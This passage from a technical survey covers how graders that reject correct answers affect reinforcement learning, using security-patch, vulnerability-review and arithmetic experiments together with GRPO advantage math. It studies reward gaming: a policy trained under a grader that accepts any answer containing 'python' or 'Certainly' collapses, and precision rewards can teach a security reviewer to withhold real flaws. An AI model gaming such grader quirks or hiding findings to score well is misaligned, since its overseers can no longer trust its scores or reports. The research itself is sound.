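| Equivalent, with harmless extra checks | 11 |
| Acceptable, but narrower than the developers' repair | 17 |
| Breaks intended functionality | 17 |

Replay accepted all 51 patches, but a third of them break the program. Some checks in these patches allow too small a range, so they stop the program on valid inputs. Others contain a memory address copied from the one run the system observed, so they may not work in the next run.

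A grader that required patches to be equivalent to the developers' repair would reject all 17 broken patches, but it would also reject 17 of the 34 acceptable ones, for an FRR of 50%. If it didn't tolerate extra checks, it would reject 28 of the 34, or 82%. Zheng and colleagues also audited two earlier repair tools. An equivalence grader would reject 18 of 23 acceptable patches from PatchAgent and 13 of 17 from San2Patch, so the problem isn't specific to CodeMechanic's unusual patches.

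These rates are accurate only if the narrower patches deserve to pass. Zheng and colleagues call CodeMechanic's output a mitigation for use until developers prepare a permanent repair, and acknowledge that it trades availability for security. A patch that stops the program on bad input could be acceptable in a file converter, where stopping is a minor inconvenience, but not in a server, where it may cut off all users.

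### Whether a narrow fix is good enough

A patch can block one dangerous access without fixing the underlying defect. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes root-cause fixes, which repair the defect, from symptom fixes, which only prevent or reduce the crash.

Researchers examined 305 patches from Codex and from their own tool, Kumushi. All had stopped the original crash, passed the project's tests and stopped every related crash that 12 hours of fuzzing had found. Three reviewers judged each patch without knowing which tool had written it. By majority vote, they classified 248 as root-cause fixes and 57 as symptom fixes.

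One bug involved audio files whose stated block size doesn't fit the number of channels. Codex's patch adds limits to the loop that decodes each block, while Kumushi's refuses the file when the program opens it. The reviewers classed Codex's patch as a symptom fix and Kumushi's as a root-cause fix. Codex's patch could still count as acceptable under Zheng and colleagues' standard, because their categories allow for patches that prevent the bad access but may silently mishandle malformed input.

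The most common symptom fix was a check at the place where the program crashed, which is what CodeMechanic is designed to write. But checks on memory limits were also the most common root-cause fix, accounting for 85 of the 248. A check can be a proper repair if its absence was the defect, but it is a symptom fix if an earlier part of the program produced the bad value.

Shen and colleagues describe a patch that stopped a crash without fixing its cause. In mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes passed a function's arguments in the wrong form. An agent added a check to one of the routines that read them, which stopped the original crash. A grader would be right to reject this patch, because similar calls could still cause the error through other routines, and some programs that didn't crash could silently use the wrong arguments.

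CodeMechanic's 17 narrower patches are harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues say such patches don't address other issues that the developers' repair fixed. If those issues are other routes to the same flaw, Wang and colleagues' objection applies. If they are separate bugs that the developers happened to fix at the same time, rejecting the patch repeats the mistake in the SymPy task, whose tests covered three issues when the description mentioned one. The audit's categories don't distinguish between these cases, so the FRR of 50% is an upper estimate for anyone who requires root-cause fixes.

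Even if a grader requires fixes to address the root cause, it shouldn't require them to be equivalent to the developers' patch. Wang and colleagues' reviewers consulted that patch but did not treat it as ground truth, because developers also often fix symptoms. Li, Shezan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. A grader that required equivalence with a defective patch would reject a better repair.

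Replay, tests and fuzzing had accepted all 57 symptom fixes, so automated checks of this kind can't yet enforce the root-cause standard. Reviewers can, though not perfectly. Pairs of Wang and colleagues' reviewers agreed, on average, on the labels for 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. A review took about 16 minutes. At that rate, the 480,000 verdicts in Xu and colleagues' fairly small training experiment would take 128,000 hours.

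## Grading the findings of an automated security review

In an automated security review, a language model reads code and reports flaws that an attacker could exploit. Each finding gives the flaw's location and type, and most also include an explanation of how the attack would work. The grader compares the findings with a list of known flaws in the code.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) gives an example from a website's sign-in function. The function returns the same error for an unknown account as for a wrong password, so that the error doesn't reveal which accounts exist. But it hashes the password only if the account exists, which takes extra time, so an attacker can still tell which accounts are real by measuring the delay. This flaw doesn't cause a crash, so a grader can't confirm the finding by replaying one, as graders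 of security fixes do. It has to rely on a record that the flaw is there.

### False alarms and false rejections

A reviewer raises a false alarm when it reports a flaw that isn't there. Security engineers call this a false positive, but papers on graders use that term for a false acceptance. The two usages conflict most when a reviewer reports a real flaw and the grader fails to match it with the list. A security benchmark counts the finding as a false positive by the reviewer, while a paper on graders would call it a false negative by the grader.

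In this field, precision and recall usually describe the reviewer. Precision is the share of its findings that are real, and recall is the share of known flaws that it found. Benchmarks use a grader to measure both, so false rejections make a good reviewer score lower than it should.

The simplest cause of a false rejection is that the grader's list of known flaws omits the one the reviewer found. Nobody knows every flaw in a large program, so researchers build these lists from publicly disclosed flaws, a company's own records, or errors they planted. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) used planted errors to test language models as general reviewers of code and documents. Each of 30 texts contained five planted errors, and the grader counted a correct finding of any other defect as a false positive.

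The list may also record the flaw under a different category. Many benchmarks use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each kind of software weakness a number. One reviewer might file the sign-in flaw as a timing difference and another as a leak of account names. Both would be right, but a grader that accepts only one number would reject one of them.

A flaw can involve several places in the code. Untrusted input may enter a program in one file and reach the database in another, and the missing check could go in either. If the list of known flaws gives only the line with the database query, a grader that compares line numbers rejects a finding that points to where the input enters.

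If a reviewer reports a real flaw but gives a different category or line from the benchmark's list, the benchmark counts the finding as a false alarm and the listed flaw as missed, which lowers both precision and recall. If the reviewer reports a real flaw that the list omits, only precision falls.

### Why rewarding precision teaches silence

Suppose a program has five real flaws, three of which are on the grader's list of known flaws. A reviewer reports all five and raises no false alarms, so its true precision is 100%. The grader matches three findings and rejects two, which gives a measured precision of 60% and a false rejection rate (FRR) of 40%.

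If measured precision is the reward in training, the reviewer gets 0.6 for this report. It would get 1 for reporting only the three listed flaws, or only one of them. The reviewer can't see the list, but over many programs it can learn which kinds of flaw tend to be listed and report only the one or two flaws most likely to be on the list.

A designer might instead give 1 point for each match and subtract points for each finding without one. Suppose the penalty is 2 points and the list contains 60% of real flaws. A finding that the reviewer knows to be real then earns, on average,

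0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

An empty report earns 0, so the reviewer does best by reporting nothing. If the penalty were 1 point, a finding the reviewer is certain of would earn 0.2 points on average and be worth reporting. But a doubtful finding would be worth reporting only if the reviewer were at least 83% sure that the flaw is real. If the grader's list of flaws were complete, 50% would be enough.

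Liu and Böhme's experiment shows how many real flaws a reviewer can lose by suppressing findings. Their tool, CREED, prompts a model to work out what a programmer assumed and when the assumption fails. They ran it on 50 functions, each with a recently disclosed flaw, and it produced 310 findings that identified 39 of the flaws. They then passed the findings to VulTrial, a system whose other agents debate and filter them. This cut the number of findings per identified flaw from 7.9 to 2.8, but it also cut the number of flaws identified from 39 to 18. The filter worked on finished findings and involved no training, but a reward that penalises findings that match no known flaw also pushes a reviewer to report fewer findings and lose real flaws as a result.

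### Accepting several categories and locations

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately insecure Python web applications, reduces mismatches by accepting more than one category and location for each flaw. It includes 676 hand-labelled flaws in 26 applications. It also labels 120 traps, which are safe code that looks dangerous, such as a login function that passes user input to a library that makes it harmless.

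A finding matches a labelled flaw if it meets three conditions:

- It names the same file.
- Its line number is within ten lines of the labelled code.
- Its CWE number is on that flaw's list of acceptable categories.

For some SQL injections, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, the list contains both CWE-89 and CWE-943. A finding can also name several locations, and a match at any one of them is enough. This helps reviewers that describe an attack as a chain of steps through several files.

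The tolerance for line numbers excludes little in code this dense with flaws. If each of the 676 labelled flaws occupied a single line and their accepted areas didn't overlap, those areas would cover about 14,000 of the applications' total of about 20,000 lines. Separating correct findings from lucky ones therefore depends heavily on the category check. None of the three conditions covers the explanation, so a reviewer can get credit for naming the right category near the right line even if its explanation is wrong.

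Wider matching doesn't give a scanner credit for finding flaws that the labellers overlooked. RealVuln counts every unmatched finding as a false alarm, including repeat reports of a flaw already matched. The scanner with the highest recall, Kolega.Dev, found 81% of the labelled flaws with a precision of 39%, which implies about 860 unmatched findings. If a third of those were real flaws missing from the list, its precision would be about 59%. The actual share may be below a third, because small applications built to teach security are easier to label completely than production code.

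How heavily a score penalises unmatched findings affects which scanner ranks first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Kolega.Dev by 60.9 to 52.4 on F1, a common score that weights precision and recall equally. Pellew and Raza prefer F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and Kolega.Dev leads on that score by 73.0 to 51.7. Favouring recall reduces the effect of an incomplete list, but it also reduces the penalty for real false alarms. Pellew and Raza disclose that they develop Kolega.Dev, and they published their labels and the scanners' outputs so that others can check them.

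#### Adding up partial matches

Song's grader adds up points for several weak signals instead of requiring every condition to hold. A finding gets 3 points for naming exactly the right line, or 1 point for naming one within five lines of it. It gets up to 4 points for sharing keywords with the reference description and 1 point for the right type of error. A finding with at least 2 points counts as a match.

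This scoring lets a finding make up for a wrong type with a good description. But a finding that names the right line passes regardless of its description, and keyword matching depends on the language of the review. Song's references are in Korean, while 20 of the 30 reviews in one set were in English. Suppose a finding identifies the right error but cites a line three lines away and gives a different type. If it is written in Korean, it needs only a quarter of the keywords to reach 2 points, but in English it may match almost none and fail.

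In one of Song's main results, two reviews by the model that wrote the texts found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The English reviews came from the model that wrote the texts, so false rejections could account for part of the gap. Song acknowledges that nobody has measured this bias.

### Scoring only the flaws already known

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) compare agents' findings with a list of confirmed flaws in code from Airbnb, where they work. The flaws came from outside researchers' reports, security tests and staff. Because the list may omit real flaws, they don't treat an unmatched finding as evidence of a false alarm, and they avoid penalising such findings by not measuring precision.

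In 40 cases, the automated reviewer saw the code change that had introduced a flaw, and in 49 it searched the whole codebase as it stood just before the fix. GPT-5.5 then read the findings and the description of the known flaw, and judged whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially reduced the problem. The findings did not need to give the exact category or line, since a developer can fix a flaw from a report that puts it in a neighbouring category.

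| Reviewer | Found in the code change | Found in the codebase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The judge can still make false rejections, and it sometimes answers "unknown". On the code changes, it answered "unknown" seven times for Sonnet 4.6 and once for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had 13 confirmed successes out of 40. If all seven unknown cases were successes, its score would be 50%, nearly level with GPT-5.5's.

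The way a reviewer describes a flaw may also affect how the finding is graded. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both noticed code that let a caller bypass an access check. Sonnet 4.6 called it an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use it to act on behalf of any user. A judge could reasonably decide that a developer would ignore the first description, but Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri warn that the judge may be penalising style when the reviewer has found the right problem. The judge, GPT-5.5, may also favour its own findings, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri have not checked its verdicts against human ones on a large scale.

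Even with an accurate judge, a score based on one known flaw per case can undervalue a review. In one of the codebase searches, the known flaw exposed private messages through one function of a web service. Sonnet 4.6 missed it but reported eight findings about missing access checks in five related functions. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think these could all be genuine but did not confirm them. The review did miss the known flaw, but a training reward based only on that flaw would give these eight findings the same zero as an empty report.

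Recall alone would also be a poor reward, because a reviewer that flagged every function would lose nothing for its false alarms and would sometimes hit the known flaw by luck. The grader therefore needs to penalize false alarms, but only when someone has good reason to believe the findings are false.

An instruction to avoid false alarms may make a reviewer withhold real flaws. Airbnb's prompt for reviewing code changes tells the model to prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising noise. Under that prompt, Sonnet 4.6 reported nothing in 74% of the cases it missed, although it made 25 tool calls per case on average. When it searched the codebase under a broader prompt, it reported something in every case it missed. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the instruction may explain only part of the difference.

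### Checking a sample of unmatched findings

To estimate precision, Liu and Böhme took the first finding that CREED reported for each of the 50 functions and investigated every one that didn't match the known flaw.

| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| Matched the known flaw | 23 |
| Unmatched, but a real flaw | 14 |
| False alarm | 13 |

Matching alone gives a precision of 46%, but the manual check raises it to 74%. A grader that relied on the list would reject 14 of the 37 correct findings in the sample, an FRR of 38%. The evidence for these 14 is fairly strong, since developers had already patched 11 of the flaws. Liu and Böhme were preparing to report the other three.

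The figures apply only to first findings. Liu and Böhme chose these because people who read a report in order see them first, but they may be better or worse than the other 260. A random sample of unmatched findings would give an estimate for the whole set. It would also take far less work than checking every finding, and researchers could add the newly confirmed flaws to the list for later tests.

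In ten of the 13 false alarms, CREED correctly described a condition under which the function would be unsafe, but other code in the program prevented that condition from arising. Liu and Böhme count these as false alarms, which makes sense for someone deciding what to fix now. But CREED was given only the function. If a training run also gives a reviewer one function at a time and penalises such findings, it penalises the reviewer for failing to account for code it wasn't shown.

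Liu and Böhme used GPT-5.4 to match findings with known flaws and tested it against two human annotators on 50 findings. It agreed with them on 48, and both disagreements were false rejections. Liu and Böhme also reviewed the 11 flaws that CREED had supposedly missed and found that the judge had wrongly failed to match two of them. CREED had therefore found 41 of the 50 flaws, and the judge had failed to credit about 5% of those 41. This is a better guide to the judge's recall than the 96% agreement, which also counts correct rejections.

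They also ran CREED on the patched version of each function. A finding that matches the known flaw before the patch should disappear afterwards. This happened for 33 functions, but for six others CREED still reported a matching finding. The original detections in those six are less convincing, because CREED may have been responding to something other than the flaw. This comparison helps guard against false acceptance when a designer makes matching more lenient.

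### Asking for an input that triggers the flaw

A grader can avoid much of the difficulty of comparing descriptions by requiring proof that a flaw exists. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the source code of a large program and the type of flaw to look for, and requires an input that triggers the flaw. Its 344 flaws come from the Linux kernel and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox.

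The grader still has to determine whether a crash came from the target flaw. A simple rule accepts any input that crashes the vulnerable version. A stricter rule, which some popular benchmarks use, also requires the fixed version to run the input and exit cleanly. Lee and colleagues compared these rules with a language-model judge that reads the input and the logs from the program's vulnerable version, fixed version and latest release. The judge checks whether the crash occurred in the expected files and was of the expected type.

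Six combinations of agent and model attempted every task, and 464 attempts succeeded. The table adds up the results across all the combinations.

| Grader | Successes rejected | FRR | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash of the vulnerable version | 0 | 0% | 117 |
| Strict rule | 204 | 44.0% | 29 |
| Language-model judge | 13 | 2.8% | 4 |

The judge's precision was 99.1% and its recall 97.2%. The strict rule and the judge differed most for GPT-5.5 on the Linux tasks, where the strict rule rejected 56 of 106 successes and the judge rejected seven. On the V8 tasks, GPT-5.5 had 49 successes, GPT-5.4 had 36 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 23. The strict rule credited them with 18, 16 and 17, which removes most of the difference between the models.

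The strict rule fails because a real fix doesn't guarantee a clean exit. The fixed version may reject the input with a harmless error code, the test machine may run out of resources, or a related flaw may remain. In one Linux task, an input triggered the target flaw in the vulnerable version, but the fixed version also crashed because of a second bug nearby. The latest version handled the input safely, which the judge could use as evidence.

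These results are strong evidence against the strict rule, but they may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy because people who check existing verdicts may be reluctant to overturn them. Lee and colleagues determined the correct verdicts by inspecting every input the judge had accepted and every rejected input that had crashed the vulnerable version. They skipped the rest because an input that never causes a crash can't demonstrate a flaw of this kind.

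The judge also had unusually good evidence. All its errors were on Linux, where the logs are less clear than the V8 and SpiderMonkey crash reports, which identify an exact file and line. A judge of written findings has no crash report, so the 97.2% may not apply to that task.

Requiring a crash also rules out many kinds of flaw, including the one in the sign-in function, and it doesn't solve the problem of unlisted flaws. During the experiments, agents found two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. The judge is instructed to give no credit for a crash from an unrelated flaw. That is fair for testing whether an agent can find a particular flaw, but a training run with the same grader would give zero reward for finding a real flaw that wasn't listed.

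### Using a static analyser as the grader

Some graders don't need a list of flaws. For example, a designer who wants a model to write secure code could use a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it and raises an alert when it detects a dangerous pattern. If the grader rewards only code that produces no alerts, it will wrongly reject code whenever the analyser raises a false alarm.

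These false alarms are common because analysers are designed not to miss anything, so they often assume that a program could take any path through its code, as Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) explain in *ZeroFalse*. The paper gives an example from the OWASP Java Benchmark, a set of small test programs. The program makes a list of three items: "safe", the user's input and "moresafe". It deletes the first item and puts the second of the remaining two, which is always "moresafe", into a database query. The user's input never reaches the query, but the analyser CodeQL reports a possible SQL injection because it doesn't track which item the program selects. A rule that allows no alerts would reject this safe program.

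Pellew and Raza cite evaluations by the US standards agency NIST in which only 8% to 30% of analysers' warnings were relevant to security. On their own benchmark, the analyser Semgrep had a precision of 20.5%, though this figure counts any real flaw missing from their list as a false alarm.

The FRR of a rule that allows no alerts is the share of safe programs that produce at least one alert, which none of these figures measures. This rate rises with program length. If each safe function independently had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, a program with 50 safe functions would have a 64% chance of rejection. When a model edits an existing program, the grader can reduce this problem by counting only new alerts.

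The rule would also accept a lot of insecure code, because Semgrep found only 17.5% of RealVuln's labelled flaws. A policy could learn to avoid patterns that cause alerts without making its code any safer.

ZeroFalse, a system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, uses a language model to filter out false alarms from CodeQL. The model receives each alert with the surrounding code, the path the data takes and instructions for that category of flaw, and classifies the alert as real or false. In a grader, this would let more safe code pass, but each real alert that the model classified as false would become a false acceptance.

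How well this works depends heavily on the model and the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both had an F1 of 0.91 on the OWASP programs. On alerts from seven real open-source projects, Grok 4 reached 0.92, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0.37. A designer who compared the two models only on the small OWASP test programs would have missed this difference.

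## How false rejections change the training update

A false rejection gives a correct answer a reward of 0 instead of 1. The effect on the policy depends on the other answers to the same prompt, because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group.

### Two groups of eight

GRPO converts the reward r of each rollout in a group into an advantage A:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

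Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the resulting change in the policy's parameters θ as

change in θ = η × average over the group of (A × ∇ log π(rollout))

where η is the learning rate and ∇ log π(rollout) is the direction that makes a rollout more likely. The update therefore makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

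The table gives the advantages in groups of eight rollouts.

| Group | Accepted correct answers | Rejected correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, none rejected | +1.00 | none | −1.00 |
| 4 correct, 1 rejected | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 1 correct, not rejected | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, rejected | none | 0 | 0 |

When the grader rejects one of the four correct answers in a group of eight, the mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.484. The rejected answer's advantage is (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or −0.77, the same as a wrong answer's, so the update makes it less likely. Each accepted answer's advantage rises from +1 to +1.29, which leaves the total positive advantage only slightly lower, at 3.87 instead of 4. The update also discourages the wrong answers less, because their advantage moves from −1 to −0.77.

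When the group has only one correct answer, rejecting it removes the whole training signal. If graded correctly, that answer would have had an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the table. Instead, all eight rewards are 0, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Xin (2026) points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that this pull remains when all the advantages are zero, so the parameters may still change, but not because of the rewards.

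A false rejection can also create a training signal where there should be none. If all eight answers are correct and the grader accepts them all, each gets an advantage of 0. If the grader rejects one, that answer gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38.

### Why hard prompts lose their signal

Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and the grader has an FRR of 40% and an FAR of zero. Each rollout then has a 6% chance of a reward instead of 10%. The chance that all eight rollouts score zero rises from 0.9⁸, or 43%, to 0.94⁸, or 61%. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the same FRR raises that chance only from 0.4% to 6%.

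Groups with no signal are common. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups in one training run. All the answers scored zero in 54.75% of the groups and all scored one in 14.5%, so the rewards provided a training signal in fewer than a third.

Xu and colleagues measured how many of these lost groups false rejections cause. In their training experiment, they had language models regrade the rollouts that Prime Verifier had graded. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong on 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so on only 35%. So the policy had found a correct answer on about three in ten of the prompts where Prime Verifier rejected every rollout. Better grading would increase the share of useful prompts by less than 15 percentage points, because it would also turn some mixed groups into groups where every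 answer is correct. The difference between the two graders narrowed later in training.

Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which all the rewards are the same. This keeps groups with no training signal out of the update, but it doesn't recover a correct answer that the grader rejected.

### The factor J

A single number, J, summarises how much random grading errors weaken the average signal. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer gets a reward with probability 1 − FRR, and a wrong one with probability FAR. One formula covers both cases:

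expected reward = FAR + (1 − FRR − FAR) × c = FAR + J × c

If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the group's expected mean reward is FAR + J × p. Subtracting it gives

(FAR + J × c) − (FAR + J × p) = J × (c − p)

The standalone FAR term cancels because it adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward. With a perfect grader, the expected difference would be c − p, and grading errors multiply it by J. If FRR is 40% and FAR is zero, J is 0.6.

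J makes it possible to compare graders that make different mixtures of errors. In Tao and colleagues' test on hard-to-grade problems, the best rule-based checker had a J of 0.68. The reward model reached at most 0.51 at the thresholds they reported, and Ma and colleagues' trained grader scored 0.43.

El Mansouri and colleagues show that J scales the average update exactly in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO does divide by it, and grading errors change the standard deviation too. Rad and colleagues derive the average difference between the advantages of correct and wrong answers:

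difference in advantage = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = FAR + J × p

Here q is the share of answers that get a reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the prompt with a 10% success rate, an FRR of 40% lowers σ from 0.30 to 0.24. Dividing by a smaller σ makes each remaining reward count for more, so the difference in advantage falls by 24% rather than 40%.

This compensation mostly disappears in small groups. The formula assumes a group large enough to contain some rewards, but a group of eight often has none. Its update is then zero, and dividing by a smaller number leaves it at zero. A direct calculation for groups of eight gives an average update 37% weaker than with a perfect grader, close to the 40% that J alone predicts.

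### Slower learning or a worse outcome

Rad and colleagues ask whether grading errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. They sort a model's possible responses to a prompt into correct and wrong approaches, then follow the total probability of the correct ones. In the simplest case, with one approach of each kind, their equation is

rate of change of p = η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

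If the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, p rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, correct and wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, and p has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers earn rewards more often than correct ones, and p falls towards 0.

If a grader never accepts a wrong answer, its J is 1 − FRR, which cannot be negative. So in this model, false rejections alone can't make the policy worse, and they stop it from learning only if the grader rejects every correct answer.

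Rad and colleagues call this result "rate, not fate" and estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. Their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. After t steps, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect grader, but only 1/t with any fixed FRR above zero. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps, instead of about three times.

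This slowdown comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. When almost every answer is correct, a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary, so σ is small and the rare wrong answer gets a very large negative advantage. False rejections make the rewards vary more, which raises σ and makes the penalty for a wrong answer much smaller.

#### What the result assumes

The analysis describes average behaviour on one prompt when errors are random, updates are small and every step uses fresh rollouts. The policy must also solve the prompt occasionally, because the equation gives no change when p is zero.

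The main result leaves out the KL penalty. When Rad and colleagues add one, p settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the reference model. A smaller J weakens the push, so p settles lower. El Mansouri and colleagues also find that, under a fixed penalty, random errors lead to a worse final policy. So with a KL penalty, false rejections can lower the final accuracy no matter how long training continues.

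Real training runs also stop after a limited number of steps, so slower learning can produce a weaker model even without a penalty. Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps and take no position on what accuracy longer training would have reached.

#### Why equal J need not mean equal cost

In their coding experiment, Rad and colleagues compared two graders, each with a J of 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and the model trained with it solved 16.0% of the test problems. The other accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones, and the model trained with it solved 14.6%. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

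The result may be explained by the formula J/σ. At a success rate of 12.8%, the grader that makes false rejections rewards only about 4% of answers, so σ is 0.19. The grader that makes false acceptances rewards 74%, so σ is 0.44. Since J is the same for both, the difference in advantage is 2.3 times as large for the grader that makes false rejections. But with groups of eight, as in the experiment, many of that grader's groups get no rewards, and its average update is only about a quarter larger when calculated directly.

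This ordering depends on the success rate p. The two cases are symmetric around 50%, so above 50% false rejections do more harm than false acceptances at the same J. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to the 1/t and 1/t² rates. But those rates favour the grader with no false rejections, and they apply when nearly all answers are correct, whereas only 13% to 16% are correct in this comparison.

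### A theorem about slower learning

Xu and colleagues offer a proof that false rejections slow GRPO at every step. They compare a policy trained on true rewards with one trained by a grader that makes false rejections. For each policy, they measure how much a step changes its output probabilities, using the KL divergence between the versions before and after the step, which they call "learnability". By their theorem, the policy trained on true rewards always changes more.

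The proof uses three premises about the policies' success rates, each measured by the rewards that the policy receives:

- **Lemma:** the policy trained on true rewards has a higher success rate at every step.
- **Assumption 1:** that policy's success rate rises at every step.
- **Assumption 2:** its success rate never doubles in a single step.

The assumptions are reasonable for typical training, though real success rates sometimes dip. The lemma is less certain because it compares two policies with different training, and Xu and colleagues say it follows from the definition of a false negative but do not prove it. It clearly holds for a single policy, since a grader that makes false rejections accepts fewer answers. With two policies, it could fail if the second learned to write all its answers in a form that the grader accepts.

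The proof has a more serious gap. It expresses the change in a policy as a function of its success rates before and after the step, then lowers both rates by the same amount to get from one policy to the other. This works only if the difference between the two policies' success rates is the same before and after the step, so the proof covers only steps in which the policy with the faulty grader improves, by its own measure, as much as the other policy does.

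The central inequality also fails for some of the values it is supposed to cover. For example, with the KL weight of 0.001 that Xu and colleagues used in training, it is false when the success rate rises from 90% to 99%. The derivation contains an algebraic error and drops some terms with second derivatives.

Even a sound proof would show only that the policy changes less, and a larger change isn't necessarily an improvement. The derivation of J and the number of prompts with no rewarded answer are better reasons to expect false rejections to slow learning.

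### When errors cluster within a group

Suppose one grader rejects each correct answer independently with a probability of 40%. Another accepts every correct answer on 60% of prompts and none on the other 40%, perhaps because the answer key uses notation the grader can't parse. Both have an average J of 0.6, but the second grader's J is 1 on some prompts and 0 on the rest.

More rollouts help only with independent errors. Suppose the policy solves each prompt 10% of the time and trains on it 12 times, with eight rollouts each time, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. If its success rate stayed the same, it would receive no reward on about 0.3% of prompts when errors are independent. When errors are clustered, it would receive no reward on at least 40% of prompts, however long training continued.

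Xin tried to measure clustering in 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to problems from three mathematics datasets. She calculated the intraclass correlation of the grader's errors. A value of 0 means that errors in the same group are no more alike than errors in different groups, and 1 means that the grader is right about all eight answers in a group or wrong about all eight. Her estimate is 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. She converts it into an effective group size:

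effective size = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

By this measure, eight verdicts on one prompt give about as much information on the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent verdicts would. The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing whitespace to 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and tuples, and 0.69 for square roots.

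These numbers probably overstate how much the grader causes errors to cluster. Xin acknowledges that prompts differ in difficulty, which can produce a correlation even if errors on each prompt are independent. She also calculated the correlation from the grader's verdicts and the answer keys, not from human judgements. She doesn't explain how she identified which verdicts were wrong. If she counted ordinary wrong answers as errors, much of the 0.53 correlation would reflect that the model fails some prompts almost every time.

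Her comparison of checkers is easier to interpret. An exact string match gave all eight answers the same reward in 67.0% of groups, compared with 64.8% for a more lenient checker that also handles fractions, percentages and reordered lists. Switching between them reversed the sign of at least one advantage in 0.83% of groups. In this sample, strict matching more often removed a group's signal than reversed an answer's advantage. The lenient checker also rejects some correct answers, so the comparison understates the effect of strict matching.

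### When errors depend on the answer's form

Random errors within a group tend to cancel over many updates because the grader rejects a different answer each time, but systematic errors push the policy in the same direction every time. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct, but five are fractions and three are decimals, and the grader rejects decimals. Each fraction gets an advantage of +0.77 and each decimal gets −1.29. With a perfect grader, every advantage would be 0, so the update only trains the policy to prefer fractions.

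A single J can't describe this grader. On prompts where it accepts no wrong answers, J is 1 for fractions and 0 for decimals, and the average depends on how often the policy writes each form. The gradient corrections that Cai and colleagues propose use average rates, so they leave some bias with this grader.

In Rad and colleagues' model, the policy concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, even with a perfect grader. If the grader always rejects that approach, the update lowers its probability, as it would for a wrong answer, and raises the probability of the accepted approaches. This can happen only if the policy already uses an accepted approach occasionally, because otherwise all the rewards are zero.

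## What models learn when correct answers are rejected

In theory, false rejections slow a policy's learning, and if the grader rejects correct answers only when they are written in one form, the policy can learn to use another. To test this, researchers need a task where they know which answers are correct, so they can measure the policy's progress separately from the grader's scores.

### An arithmetic experiment with known answers

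Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. In each run, the grader made one kind of error. They tested the trained models on 500 more problems, using an error-free grader. Before training, Qwen got 21% right and OLMo got 16%.

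Two of the rules in the table concern `\[`, the LaTeX marker that starts a displayed equation.

| The grader's error during training | Qwen, final accuracy | OLMo, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
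| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

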